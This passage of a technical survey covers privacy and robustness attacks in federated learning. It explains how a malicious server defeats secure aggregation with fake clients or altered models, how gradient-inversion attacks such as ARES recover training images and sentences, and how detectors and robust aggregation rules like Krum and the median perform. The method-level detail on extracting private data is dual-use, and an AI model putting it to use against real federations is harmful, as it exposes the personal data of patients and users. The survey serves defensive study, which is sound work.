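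Moving the selection to an independent organisation would help, but the server would still decide who had dropped out. Suppose the organisation picks ten clients, six fake and four real, and $t$ is seven. The server declares that three of the real clients have dropped out, which leaves seven survivors, just enough to complete the round. All seven sign the same list, and the total contains only one real update. If a round has too few fakes, the server can abandon it and wait for one with more.

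Gilbert concludes that secure aggregation cannot withstand a fully malicious server unless clients can trust some third party, and that this only moves the trust elsewhere. The alternative in Gilbert's thesis is for clients to add noise to their updates. This still protects a client that the server has isolated, but it reduces accuracy, as added noise usually does.

Newer protocols limit what the server can do but don't eliminate the problem. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity, describes a protocol that makes the server commit to one fixed list of public keys. Clients check each key against that list, and signed messages record which clients the server included. However, the protocol assumes that the server behaves honestly while clients register, which is when fake clients would enter. Hospitals,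 unlike phones, can avoid relying on this assumption by exchanging keys directly.

### A server that changes the model

Secure aggregation protects the updates that clients submit, but those updates depend on the model, which the server supplies. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can exploit this dependence by sending different models to different clients.

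In the simplest attack, the server sends the proper model to client 1 and sends the other clients a model that produces a gradient of zero on any data. Clients 2 and 3 then contribute 0 instead of 5 and 4, so the total is 3, which is client 1's update. The masks still work as designed, and the attack succeeds with any number of other clients. The server also knows whose update it has, so anonymity is lost as well.

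Clients 2 and 3 could notice that their gradients were zero and withdraw, leaving too few clients for the server to unmask anything. A subtler attack avoids this by changing the behaviour of as few as two parameters out of millions. In the target's model, these parameters have a nonzero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. In the other clients' models, their gradient is always zero, so the server can tell from the total whether the target has that image. On ResNet-20, an image network, the server was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images. The errors were all false alarms, often caused by similar images.

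Pasquini and colleagues also proposed a defence in which each pair of clients computes its masks from both their shared seed and the model each received. If two clients have different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless result. The defence adds no extra round of messages, but it requires a trustworthy registry of keys and cannot stop the server from sending the same altered model to everyone.

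### Making single examples survive averaging

A malicious server can still recover individual examples if it sends every client the same altered model. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient normally gives a mixture of the examples in the batch, but the server can choose the parameters so that the division gives individual examples.

A batch might contain three pictures with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A neuron that responds to every picture brighter than 0.4 responds to the last two, and one that responds to every picture brighter than 0.6 responds only to the last. If both neurons give each picture the same weight in the gradient, the difference between their gradients comes entirely from the picture with brightness 0.5. With hundreds of such neurons, most pictures are alone between two neighbouring thresholds. Adding up the updates of many clients doesn't undo this separation,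 but it does make more pictures share a gap between thresholds.

Fowl and colleagues introduced this method in *Robbing the Fed* in October 2021, but they had to add a layer at the front of the network. In December 2021, Boenisch and colleagues published *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, whose method could use layers the network already had if the inputs contained no negative numbers. In 2022, Wen and colleagues published *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, in which the server changes the last layer so that one example dominates the gradient of a whole batch.

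*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent experiment. Its attack changes only the network's parameters, not its structure. It separates the examples in a fully connected layer deeper in the network, so it recovers each example's internal representation instead of the example itself. The representation often contains fewer numbers than the original, so many different images would fit it. The attack picks the image that can be described with the fewest wave patterns. Real photographs usually need only a few, which is also why they compress well.

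Gong and colleagues tested ARES on five image collections, using a small network with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two fully connected layers. They measured the results in PSNR, a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. A score of 20 means a typical pixel error of 10% of the brightness range, and 40 means 1%.

| Images | ARES, batch of 32 | ARES, batch of 64 | ARES, batch of 256 | *Robbing the Fed*, batch of 256 |
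|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 105 | 94 | 42 | 13 |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 92 | 90 | 37 | 15 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 105 | 91 | 42 | 15 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 121 | 70 | 38 | 15 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 107 | 67 | 33 | 15 |

None of the four tested attacks that leave the model unaltered produced anything recognisable from batches of 256. Scores around 100 mean practically perfect copies, including of medical images. The scores for batches of 256 are harder to interpret because they are averages. An average of 40, for example, can come from one perfect image scoring 100 and two failures scoring 10 each.

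The recovery rate in these experiments is the share of examples that the attack separates from the rest of the batch, regardless of image quality. With batches of 32, it was 97% or 93%, depending on which of two alternatives to ReLU the network used. For larger batches, Gong and colleagues derived a formula that predicts a rate above 80% for 384 examples if the network has two suitable layers of 1,024 neurons. Measured rates differed from its predictions by 3.5% on average. On a network of only fully connected layers, ARES improved on the recovery rate of *Robbing the Fed* by 11% for batches of 64 and 28% for batches of 256. On the convolutional network, the two had about equal recovery rates, but ARES produced better images.

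Secure aggregation did not stop the attack in a test with ten clients. The average score was 54 when the clients had 320 images in total and 52 when they had 640. But the server sent each client a different model, which the defence by Pasquini and colleagues would have prevented. Adding noise through differential privacy was more effective. At an ε of 10, which is a weak guarantee, the score for batches of 32 photographs fell to about 20. Stronger noise made the trained model much less accurate.

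All of these experiments used four-layer networks, far smaller than most image models in use. Gong and colleagues also tried the attack on FedAvg with several rounds of local training, where it again did better than *Robbing the Fed*, but only with batches of eight.

### Can clients detect an altered model?

The model is the only thing from the server that a client can examine, and the client can do so before sending anything back. Many attacks depend on the client not examining it. Diana and colleagues, whose attack on tables of numbers also requires altered weights, explicitly assume that clients train whatever model they receive without checking it.

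Some alterations are easy to find. An ordinary convolutional layer extracts features from an image, so a layer that passes the image through unchanged is suspicious. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), Garov and colleagues proposed a more general check that divides the length of the largest gradient from a single example by the total length of the others in the batch. If four examples have gradients of length 1, 1, 1 and 9, the ratio is 9/3, or 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model singles out one example.

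Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, found that this check misses *Robbing the Fed*, because that attack separates many examples at once and none of them dominates. They designed a detector that looks for unusual changes in the model itself. Before normal training, the client trains the model for five steps on 128 of its own examples. After each step, the detector records the mean, the spread and the largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target, such as the first and last fully connected layers. It compares each new value $x$ with the earlier ones by computing

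$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the earlier values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If a layer's average weight has stayed around 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.001, a jump to 0.020 gives a Z-score of 10. When any score exceeds a threshold, the client sits out the round. The procedure took less than a second, although on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

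Wang and Li give no detection or false-alarm rate. Their evidence is a set of Z-scores for one attack, by Wen and colleagues, on a single image network. The highest score was almost 100 billion, while an unaltered network stayed below 4,000 during ordinary training, so this attack is easy to tell apart. But 4,000 is very high for an honest model, probably because five steps provide so little history that $\sigma$ can be close to zero, and a harmless change can then look enormous. Some of the attack's other scores were only about 2,000, which is within the honest range. Wang and Li don't state their threshold, and the honest scores came from training on pooled data, not from clients whose data differ.

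False alarms matter because clients train so often. Training the Japanese keyboard model described earlier would have involved 19.5 million checks if every phone had run a detector in every round. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would have produced 19,500 warnings even with no attack.

Some evidence suggests that detection also works against attacks designed to be inconspicuous. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) studied recent attacks whose inventors described them as far stealthier than the early ones. They looked for weight patterns very unlikely to arise by chance, and for abnormal behaviour of the error and gradients during training. These checks detected the attacks in several configurations without any change to the training protocol.

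### Are these attacks too conspicuous to matter?

Wang and Li believe that an attack that extracts a lot of data either leaves visible traces or works only under unrealistic conditions. For example, a server that adds a layer to the network will usually fail because standard software rejects or ignores parameters that don't fit the client's own copy.

The hardest case for Wang and Li's argument is SEER, an attack that Garov and colleagues published together with their gradient check. The attacker trains the model to leak, along with a secret decoder, instead of setting parameters by hand, so the result looks much like an ordinary model. SEER can recover one image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li reply that it depends on batch normalisation, which adjusts each example's values according to the rest of the batch. This lets the model pick out, say, the darkest picture in any batch. Many newer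 networks use other techniques that treat each example separately, partly because batch normalisation works badly when clients have different data. Wang and Li add that several steps of local training would overwrite the parameters SEER relies on.

These are good reasons to think that SEER would fail in many real federations, but they don't show that a detector would catch it, and Wang and Li report no detection results for SEER. ARES came out nine months after their paper. It needs neither batch normalisation nor an extra layer, but it relies on layers that pass images through almost unchanged and on a layer whose neurons all have the same weights. A client that looked for these patterns would probably find them, but Gong and colleagues did not test ARES against any detector. None of these studies tested an attacker who knew which detector the clients used and tried to evade it.

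A server can train honestly for thousands of rounds and send an altered model only once, to one client. If that client runs no check, it has no reason to suspect the attack. The server can then discard that round's result, which is useless for training, and continue from the proper model.

Whether the client runs a check depends on who wrote its software. A hospital with its own engineers can keep a copy of the network's structure, inspect every model and refuse to train a suspicious one. The objection is strong for hospitals that do this. A phone normally downloads the training program from the same server as the model, so it may have no independent copy to compare with. Any detector on the phone would probably also come from the company that runs the server. Such a detector could still expose an intruder who had taken over the server, but it offers little protection against the company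 itself.

Even a perfect detector of altered models would not protect a client if the server had faked all the others. The server could send every client the same unaltered model, subtract the fake clients' updates from the total, and try to reconstruct the real client's data from the remaining update.

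## What happens when clients see each other's updates

If clients don't trust the server to choose among their updates, they could choose for themselves. The server would forward every update to every client, and each client would average only those it trusted. The server could then no longer secretly discard honest updates. But every client would see the others' individual updates and the model they started from, which is the information a curious server uses to attempt the reconstruction attacks described above. If five hospitals send their updates only to a server, only the server's operator can attempt these attacks. If the hospitals also see each other's updates, each can attempt them on the other four. Secure aggregation can't prevent this, because it would hide the updates that the clients want to inspect.

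Sending every client's update to every other client would use too much data to be practical on phones. In the Japanese keyboard federation, each phone would have to download 6,499 updates per round. If the model had a million parameters of four bytes each, that would be about 26 gigabytes.

Hospitals could manage the traffic. But even in an ordinary federation, where they see only the combined result, one hospital may be able to read another's data.

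### Recovering sentences from the average

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that a client can recover other clients' sentences word for word from the models the server sends out. The attacker follows the protocol and never sees an individual update. It receives the model $\theta_t$ in one round and $\theta_{t+1}$ in the next. If $c$ clients took part and the step size was $\eta$, it can compute the average gradient $G$ and then remove its own gradient to get $R$, the average of the others:

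$$G = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

If the gradients of four clients average 3 and the attacker's own gradient is 6, the other three average (4 × 3 − 6)/3 = 2. The attacker must know the step size and the number of clients, and if FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, it must also know its own share of the total data. It already has the model's structure and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A phone that takes part only once receives just one of the two models the attack requires, so the attack suits institutions, or someone who controls phones in successive rounds.

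Recovering text from $R$ is difficult because it mixes the text of all the other clients. DAGER, the attack on text described earlier, fails once the batch contains as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the length of the vectors that represent tokens). The combined text of a few clients can easily exceed that limit.

Shrikanth and colleagues get past this limit by recovering some sentences at a time. The attacker first lists the tokens in the other clients' text. If the model has separate tables for input and output tokens, only these tokens have nonzero gradients in the input table. In one test, this method found 866 of 921 tokens, with no false positives. The attacker then builds candidate sentences from the list, one token at a time, and keeps those that the model scores as fluent and that fit the gradient of the output table, which contains information about the words before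 each token.

Most candidate sentences are wrong, so the attacker computes the gradient that each one would have produced and compares it with $R$, token by token. Suppose a candidate would produce gradients of 8, −16 and 24 for three of its tokens, and $R$ contains 2, −4 and 6. All three ratios are 0.25, which is strong evidence that a client trained on that sentence. If the ratios were 0.25, 0.9 and −0.1, the attacker would reject the candidate. The attacker multiplies the gradient of each confirmed sentence by its ratio, subtracts the result from $R$ and repeats the process on the remainder. This reveals sentences whose gradients were hidden by those of the confirmed ones.

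The ratio also shows how much a sentence counted in the average. A client could use it to check part of the server's arithmetic, but only by reading its peers' data.

In the main test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 32 sentences from film reviews. Each sentence had up to 16 tokens, so the aggregate held up to 2,048, about 2.7 times the hidden dimension of 768. The first pass of the attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false recoveries. Shrikanth and colleagues give a headline recovery figure of 80.2% for aggregates of up to four times the hidden dimension. In one test on Enron emails, at 2.7 times the hidden dimension, the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences. The recovered text included a home address and telephone numbers. With 1,024 tokens, an attack took 11 to 19 minutes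 on one data-centre graphics card.

The attack weakens as the aggregate grows. It recovered just over 40% of 512 short film-review sentences, and almost nothing from the largest aggregates. The reported precision of 100% also depends on short sentences. When Shrikanth and colleagues allowed emails of up to 64 tokens, 80% of the accepted sentences were correct, and at 96 tokens only two thirds were. DAGER and two other attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any test. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DAGER, which cannot detect a sentence's last token and so cannot recover a sentence exactly even if it gets everything else right. The new attack also did better on partial matches in almost all settings.

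The type of model matters more. The full attack works only on models whose first feed-forward layer processes each token without its context. GPT-2 and Mistral are built differently, and a reduced version did much worse on them. On GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences across all tests, and 38 of them were correct. On Mistral, it recovered 7 of 32.

Secure aggregation offers no protection, because the attack needs only the total. A server that sees only the total could also run it. Neither limiting the length of the gradients nor varying the number of local training steps had any effect. Random noise stopped the attack at every strength tested, but Shrikanth and colleagues don't report how the noise affected the model's accuracy. A later version of this attack may tolerate more noise, as TIGER tolerated more than the earlier DAGER.

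### Sabotage as a way of spying

A client can also alter its own update to make its peers reveal more. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a single client that does this to reconstruct other clients' images. Poorly trained models tend to leak more, so the attacker tries to keep the model poorly trained. To do this, the attacker can reverse the sign of its gradient, send random numbers, or train on mislabelled images.

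The attacker computes the average gradient from two successive models and searches for images that would have produced it. It knows the number of clients and the batch size but not the aggregation rule, so it tries several, such as the mean and an approximate median, and keeps the one that best fits the observed change between the models.

Yue and colleagues tested this with ten clients on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). All three kinds of sabotage reduced the attacker's reconstruction error, and reversing the sign usually reduced it most. Reversing the sign also lowered the model's final accuracy on digits from 81% to 48%.

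When the attacker only listened, all four robust aggregation rules that Yue and colleagues tried as defences made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did, partly because these rules often use fewer updates. Krum, for example, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so the change in the model comes from one client instead of ten. The rules can also slow training, which keeps the model longer in the early state where it leaks more. Results against sign reversal were mixed. The median made reconstruction harder on pictures of clothes. A rule called DnC raised the model's accuracy on the same pictures from 46% to 61%, but it could leave the clients' data more exposed than with no defence.

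Noise that clients added themselves had a similar side effect. In the first 20 rounds, stronger noise made reconstruction easier, apparently because it slowed training more than it hid the data. Later in training, it did protect the clients. But noise could also sharply reduce accuracy, which fell from 59% to 17% on pictures of clothes with the strongest noise and an attacker who mislabelled images. Clients facing an active attacker were worse off with noise and Krum combined than with no defence. Encrypting the updates does not help, Yue and colleagues point out, because the attacker works from the model that the server sends to everyone.

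These effects were small, however, and the reconstructions were poor. In the first round, the typical pixel error was 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothes. If black is 0 and white is 1, as is usual, colouring every digit picture the same dark grey would give an error of about 0.31. The paper's examples show recognisable shapes, but they are much less accurate than the near-perfect copies that a malicious server can obtain. In a comparison after ten rounds, mislabelling only reduced the error for digits from 0.291 to 0.278. The paper's theorem sets an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it doesn't prove that the actual error falls when training slows. The experiments show that a defence against sabotage can weaken privacy, but not that this attack is a serious threat to hospitals, which would notice a model that stopped improving.

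A more selective attack would be harder to notice. In *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker makes the model worse at only one class, such as one diagnosis. Honest clients with examples of that class then produce unusually large gradients for them, which dominate the average. The attacker blends its harmful update with a normal one to get past filters. The attack recovered images from batches of 32, even when the attacker had no examples of the class, and it worked against four robust aggregation rules.

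### Choosing what to share

Some systems do let clients choose what to upload and download. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015), which predates FedAvg, each participant trains on its own data, ranks the parameter changes by size, and chooses which to upload, perhaps the largest 1%. The server adds these to the shared parameters. The participant also chooses what fraction of the shared parameters to download, starting with those that participants have updated most often.

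Sharing a small part of the update was often enough. The table gives the best accuracy that Shokri and Shmatikov report for networks that recognise handwritten digits and house numbers. A participant working alone trained on 600 digits or 1,000 house numbers.

| | All data in one place | Sharing 10% | Sharing 1% | Sharing 0.1% | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 93.2% |
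| House numbers | 93.0% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 74.8% | 81.8% |

Shokri and Shmatikov's system lets participants control what they reveal, but not whose updates they use. If three participants add 3, 5 and 4 to a parameter, a fourth can download the total of 12 or keep its own value, but it cannot leave out the 5. In most of the experiments, participants downloaded everything. Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that participants might be curious but would not send harmful updates, so they had little reason to let participants choose between peers.

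Selective sharing also protects less than the percentages suggest. The earlier experiments showed that the largest entries help an attacker most and that pruning hardly affects CI-Net. Shokri and Shmatikov offered differential privacy as extra protection, but they stated the privacy budget per shared number. With a budget of 1 per number, sharing 1% of a network with 105,506 parameters gives a total $\varepsilon$ of about 1,055 for each pass over the data, far too high to be a meaningful guarantee.

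Two years later, *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) described an attack on this kind of system by an ordinary participant. The attacker trains a generator, a network that produces images, and uses the shared model to classify them. If the model has a class called "Alice", the generator learns to produce faces that the model classifies as Alice. The attacker then labels these faces "Eve" and trains on them. When the victim next trains on real photographs of Alice, its update has to correct the effect of the false label, which puts more detail about her face into the shared model.

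The attack produces images that resemble the victim's photographs, not the photographs themselves. If the class is horses, the attacker learns only what horses generally look like, but if the class is one person's face, the attacker learns what that person looks like. Differential privacy for individual records doesn't prevent this, because it hides whether the victim has a certain photograph, not what the person in the photographs looks like. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative learning could be worse for privacy than collecting all the data centrally, since any participant might spy on any other.

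### Learning without a server

Peer-to-peer learning removes the server. Each participant trains its own copy of the model, sends it to a few neighbours, and averages their models with its own. Because it chooses its neighbours and does the averaging itself, it knows which models it used and how much weight each had, unlike a client in an ordinary federation.

Participants can choose only their immediate neighbours, whose models already contain contributions from participants further away. These contributions fade with distance. In a chain, the fifth participant's update reaches the first with a weight of only 1/54. Participants' copies of the model therefore differ for much of the training, and each reflects its owner's data more than a shared model would.

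*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) shows that, without a central server, one participant can isolate another's update. Suppose a victim has two neighbours, and one of them, the attacker, is also connected to the other. For a certain parameter, the victim's model has the value 2, the attacker's 4 and the third participant's 6. The victim averages these to get 4, trains, and sends out 4.5. The attacker has seen all three values, so it knows that the victim started from 4 and that its update is 0.5. It can then try to reconstruct the victim's data just as a curious server would. The attacker needs to be connected to the victim and all the victim's neighbours for only two consecutive rounds. It doesn't need to know who those neighbours are, because it can test which combination of earlier models best explains the victim's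 new one.

The attacker can also take control of the victim's model. If a parameter is 2 in the victim's model and 6 in the third participant's, and the attacker wants the average to be 10, it sends 3 × 10 − (2 + 6) = 22. It can then plant the same kinds of altered parameters as a malicious server could. The attacker needs to send its model last, but Pasquini and colleagues got comparable results using the other participants' models from the previous round.

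Adding or removing connections doesn't solve the problem. With few neighbours, each model reflects more of its owner's data, so it is easier to tell whether a given record was in the training set. With many neighbours, an attacker sees enough models to isolate individual updates. Participants could use secure aggregation among neighbours, but two colluding participants can defeat it if their totals cover the same models except that only one includes the victim's. The difference between the totals is the victim's model. If everyone connects to everyone else and secure aggregation works as intended, privacy against passive attackers is as good as in an ordinary federation, but each participant handles as much traffic as a server.

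Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peer-to-peer learning offers no security advantage over federated learning. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that attackers can connect to anyone they like. Five hospitals could fix their connections by contract, and they might reasonably trust each other more than a company that runs a server. Pasquini and colleagues accept that choosing trustworthy neighbours can make the system secure, but only under strong assumptions about how those neighbours behave and how well they protect their computers. If the participants instead appoint a central organiser to decide who connects to whom, a malicious organiser could connect to everyone and become as powerful as a malicious server.

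### Can a client judge a peer's update?

A hospital that sees every update still has to decide which ones are good, and it can compare them only with its own model and data. One peer-to-peer rule, self-centred clipping, limits how far any neighbour can move a participant's model from its current state. Pasquini and colleagues found that this made their attacks more effective in some cases. A participant that gives less weight to others sends its neighbours a model that contains more information about its own data.

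A client's own model may also be a poor standard for judging its peers' updates. In Shokri and Shmatikov's experiments, a participant that trained alone on 1,000 images of house numbers misread almost one in five. If a peer's update conflicts with such a model, the peer may well be right, and the participant joined to benefit from such corrections.

The participant could instead test the shared model with and without the peer's update on examples it has kept out of training. Suppose it has 600 examples and the update changes the model's answer on 20 of them, 12 for the better and 8 for the worse. An update with no real effect on accuracy would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The participant could easily detect an update that ruins the model, but most updates have much smaller effects, especially when the server averages them with many others.

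More examples of the same kind would reduce random error but not bias. A hospital that has never treated a rare disease cannot test whether an update improves diagnosis of that disease. It may even reject the update for slightly worsening results on its own patients, although the update contains the knowledge it most needs from its peers. Testing on its own patients is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

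In *SMTFL*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025) also argue that one update from a client with little data has too small an effect to judge directly. Their system judges clients in groups of three, which also hides the individual updates. One client splits its update into two random-looking parts and gives one to each of the others. If its update is 3, it might send −7 to the second client and 10 to the third. The second adds its own update of 5 to the −7 and sends the result, −2, to the third. The third adds the 10 and its own update of 4, and sends the total, 12, to the server. The actual protocol adds further random numbers, which the server removes at the end.

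If a group's total makes the model worse, all three clients in the group get a bad mark. The groups change from round to round, so an honest client shares the blame only occasionally, while a malicious one collects marks until the system expels it. Zhao and colleagues report that this method identified malicious clients with over 95% accuracy and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest ones. But their malicious clients sent bad updates in every round, and one that did so only occasionally would collect marks more slowly. The clients also still depend on the server to combine the groups' totals correctly, which Zhao and colleagues assume it does.

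## Filtering bad updates without clean data

Clients are poorly placed to judge each other's updates, so the server usually does this. Without clean data, even an honest server that sees every update can only compare the updates with one another. Many robust aggregation rules work this way, and all of them can lose honest information when a client's data are unusual.

### One client can move an average anywhere

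Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one Byzantine client. If all $n$ clients have equal weight and the attacker wants the average to equal $U$, it sends

$$b = nU - \sum_{\text{others}} x_i .$$

Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4. A fifth client can make the average −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 4 = −54. Weighting the clients unequally doesn't prevent this unless the attacker's weight is zero. The attacker must know the other updates to set the average to an exact value, but can ruin the model without knowing them.

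The server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This is always the update closest to the average, so the rule stops one attacker but not two. If one attacker sends 100 alongside the four honest updates and an accomplice sends 20.8, the average of all six is 20.8, and the server picks the accomplice's update.

### What each rule discards

The main robust rules avoid this problem in different ways. In the examples below, five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 for one parameter, and the server allows for one attacker. The mean is 1.8.

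The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 1.0. The result would be the same if the last client had sent five million. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server allows for, and averages the rest. Here it drops the last client's value along with 0.9, even though 0.9 looks normal, and averages 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to get about 1.03.

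Because these two rules treat each parameter separately, they can return an update that resembles nobody's. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and everything the clients learned is lost. The geometric median treats each update as a whole and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - v \rVert .$$

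For these three updates it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. With only one parameter, it is the ordinary median.

To find the update closest to its neighbours, Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, gives each client the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$. With five clients and one attacker, only the two nearest neighbours count. Each 1.0 scores 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 and 5.0 scores 31.21. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, 1.0. A distant accomplice no longer helps an attacker, because the score leaves out the distance to it. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. If $m$ is four, it averages everything except 5.0 and also returns 1.0.

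Centered clipping starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous round's result, and shortens every difference from it that is longer than a radius $\tau$:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

If the guess is 1.0 and the radius is 0.2, the differences are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 4.0. The rule shortens the last one to 0.2, so the result is 1.0 + 0.2/5 = 1.04.

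| Rule | Result | What it discards | Clients needed to withstand $f$ attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | Nothing | Cannot withstand any |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | All but the middle of each parameter's values | More than $2f$ |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | The $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter | More than $2f$ |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | How far away each update is, but not its direction | More than $2f$ |
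| Krum | 1.0 | All updates except one | More than $2f+2$ |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | The updates with the highest scores | More than $2f$ |
| Centered clipping | 1.04 | The part of a difference that exceeds the radius | More than $2f$, with an ideal radius |

The minimum number of clients for Krum comes from the original proof. Later proofs for a slightly different version need only more than $2f$ clients. Engineers have long preferred Multi-Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

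### Two explanations for the same numbers

All the robust rules give 5.0 little or no influence. Whether that is right depends on who sent it. If all five clients are honest, the right answer is 1.8. If the client that sent 5.0 is malicious, the right answer is 1.0, the mean of the other four. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must return the same result $r$. Since 1.0 and 1.8 are 0.8 apart,

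$$|r - 1.0| + |r - 1.8| \ge 0.8 ,$$

and at least one of the two errors is 0.4 or more. A rule that returns 1.4 is wrong by 0.4 either way. The median is exactly right if 5.0 is malicious and wrong by 0.8 if it is honest. Picking the result at random doesn't help, because the same inequality then holds for the average errors.

The server would still face this problem if it knew that exactly one client was malicious. The attacker might have sent 0.9, while the client that sent 5.0 was honest and had unusual data. The right answer would then be the mean of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, which is 2.025. Any rule would be wrong by more than 0.5 in at least one of the two cases.

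The millions of numbers in a real update don't always help the server detect an attack, because an attacker can invent a dataset and train on it correctly. Its update will then be exactly what an honest client with those data would send. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the same dilemma: a strange update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or a valuable source of specialised data.

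This argument can be turned into a limit for every rule. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule $F$ by a robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which compares its error with the differences between honest clients. For every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, with average update $\bar{x}_S$, the rule must satisfy

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2 .$$

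Suppose four clients send 0, one sends 1, and one of the five is malicious. The honest clients may be the four that sent 0. They don't differ at all, so the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the attacker may instead be one of the clients that sent 0. The honest updates are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so no rule can have a coefficient below 1/3. For $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, the same argument gives

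$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the limit is 0.125. Under the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues, Krum's coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates. Because the ranges overlap, these bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in the worst case, although it usually does better in experiments.

The limit rises without bound as the share of malicious clients approaches half. If two of four clients are malicious, and one pair sends 1 while the other sends 1,000, the server cannot tell which pair is honest. Every rule in the table therefore needs an honest majority. In a federation of phones, an attacker can easily overturn that majority by adding fake clients.

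### When honest clients differ

If all clients draw their data from the same source, their honest updates differ only by chance, and more data per client makes them more alike. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in this setting. The error that attackers add shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per client, so four times as much data halves it.

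This remedy fails when clients hold different kinds of data. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic will send different updates however many patients each has. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient (a measure of how far the model is from fitting the honest clients' data as well as possible) below some constant times $\delta G^2$, where $\delta$ is the proportion of attackers. More rounds of training don't lower this limit. Allouah and colleagues showed in *Fixing by Mixing* that, after enough rounds, training with a rule whose coefficient is $\kappa$ brings the squared gradient to at most $4\kappa G^2$.

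A fixed limit $G^2$ is itself optimistic, because the differences between clients can grow as the model gets worse. In one example from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, two clients fit a model with a single parameter $\theta$. One client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0. Their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore allows the variance to reach $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared average gradient. Its proof constructs two groups of clients that could each be the honest ones and shows that any model must fit one of them badly. No algorithm can give a guarantee unless

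$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

The malicious share of clients must be below a third if $B^2$ is 1, and below a quarter if $B^2$ is 2. An honest majority is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

Robust rules can fail even without an attacker. If six clients send 1 and five send −1, the mean is about 0.09, but the median and Krum both return 1, so five clients have no influence. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 20 honest clients on a dataset of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others.

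| Rule | Accuracy, clients with similar data | Accuracy, clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
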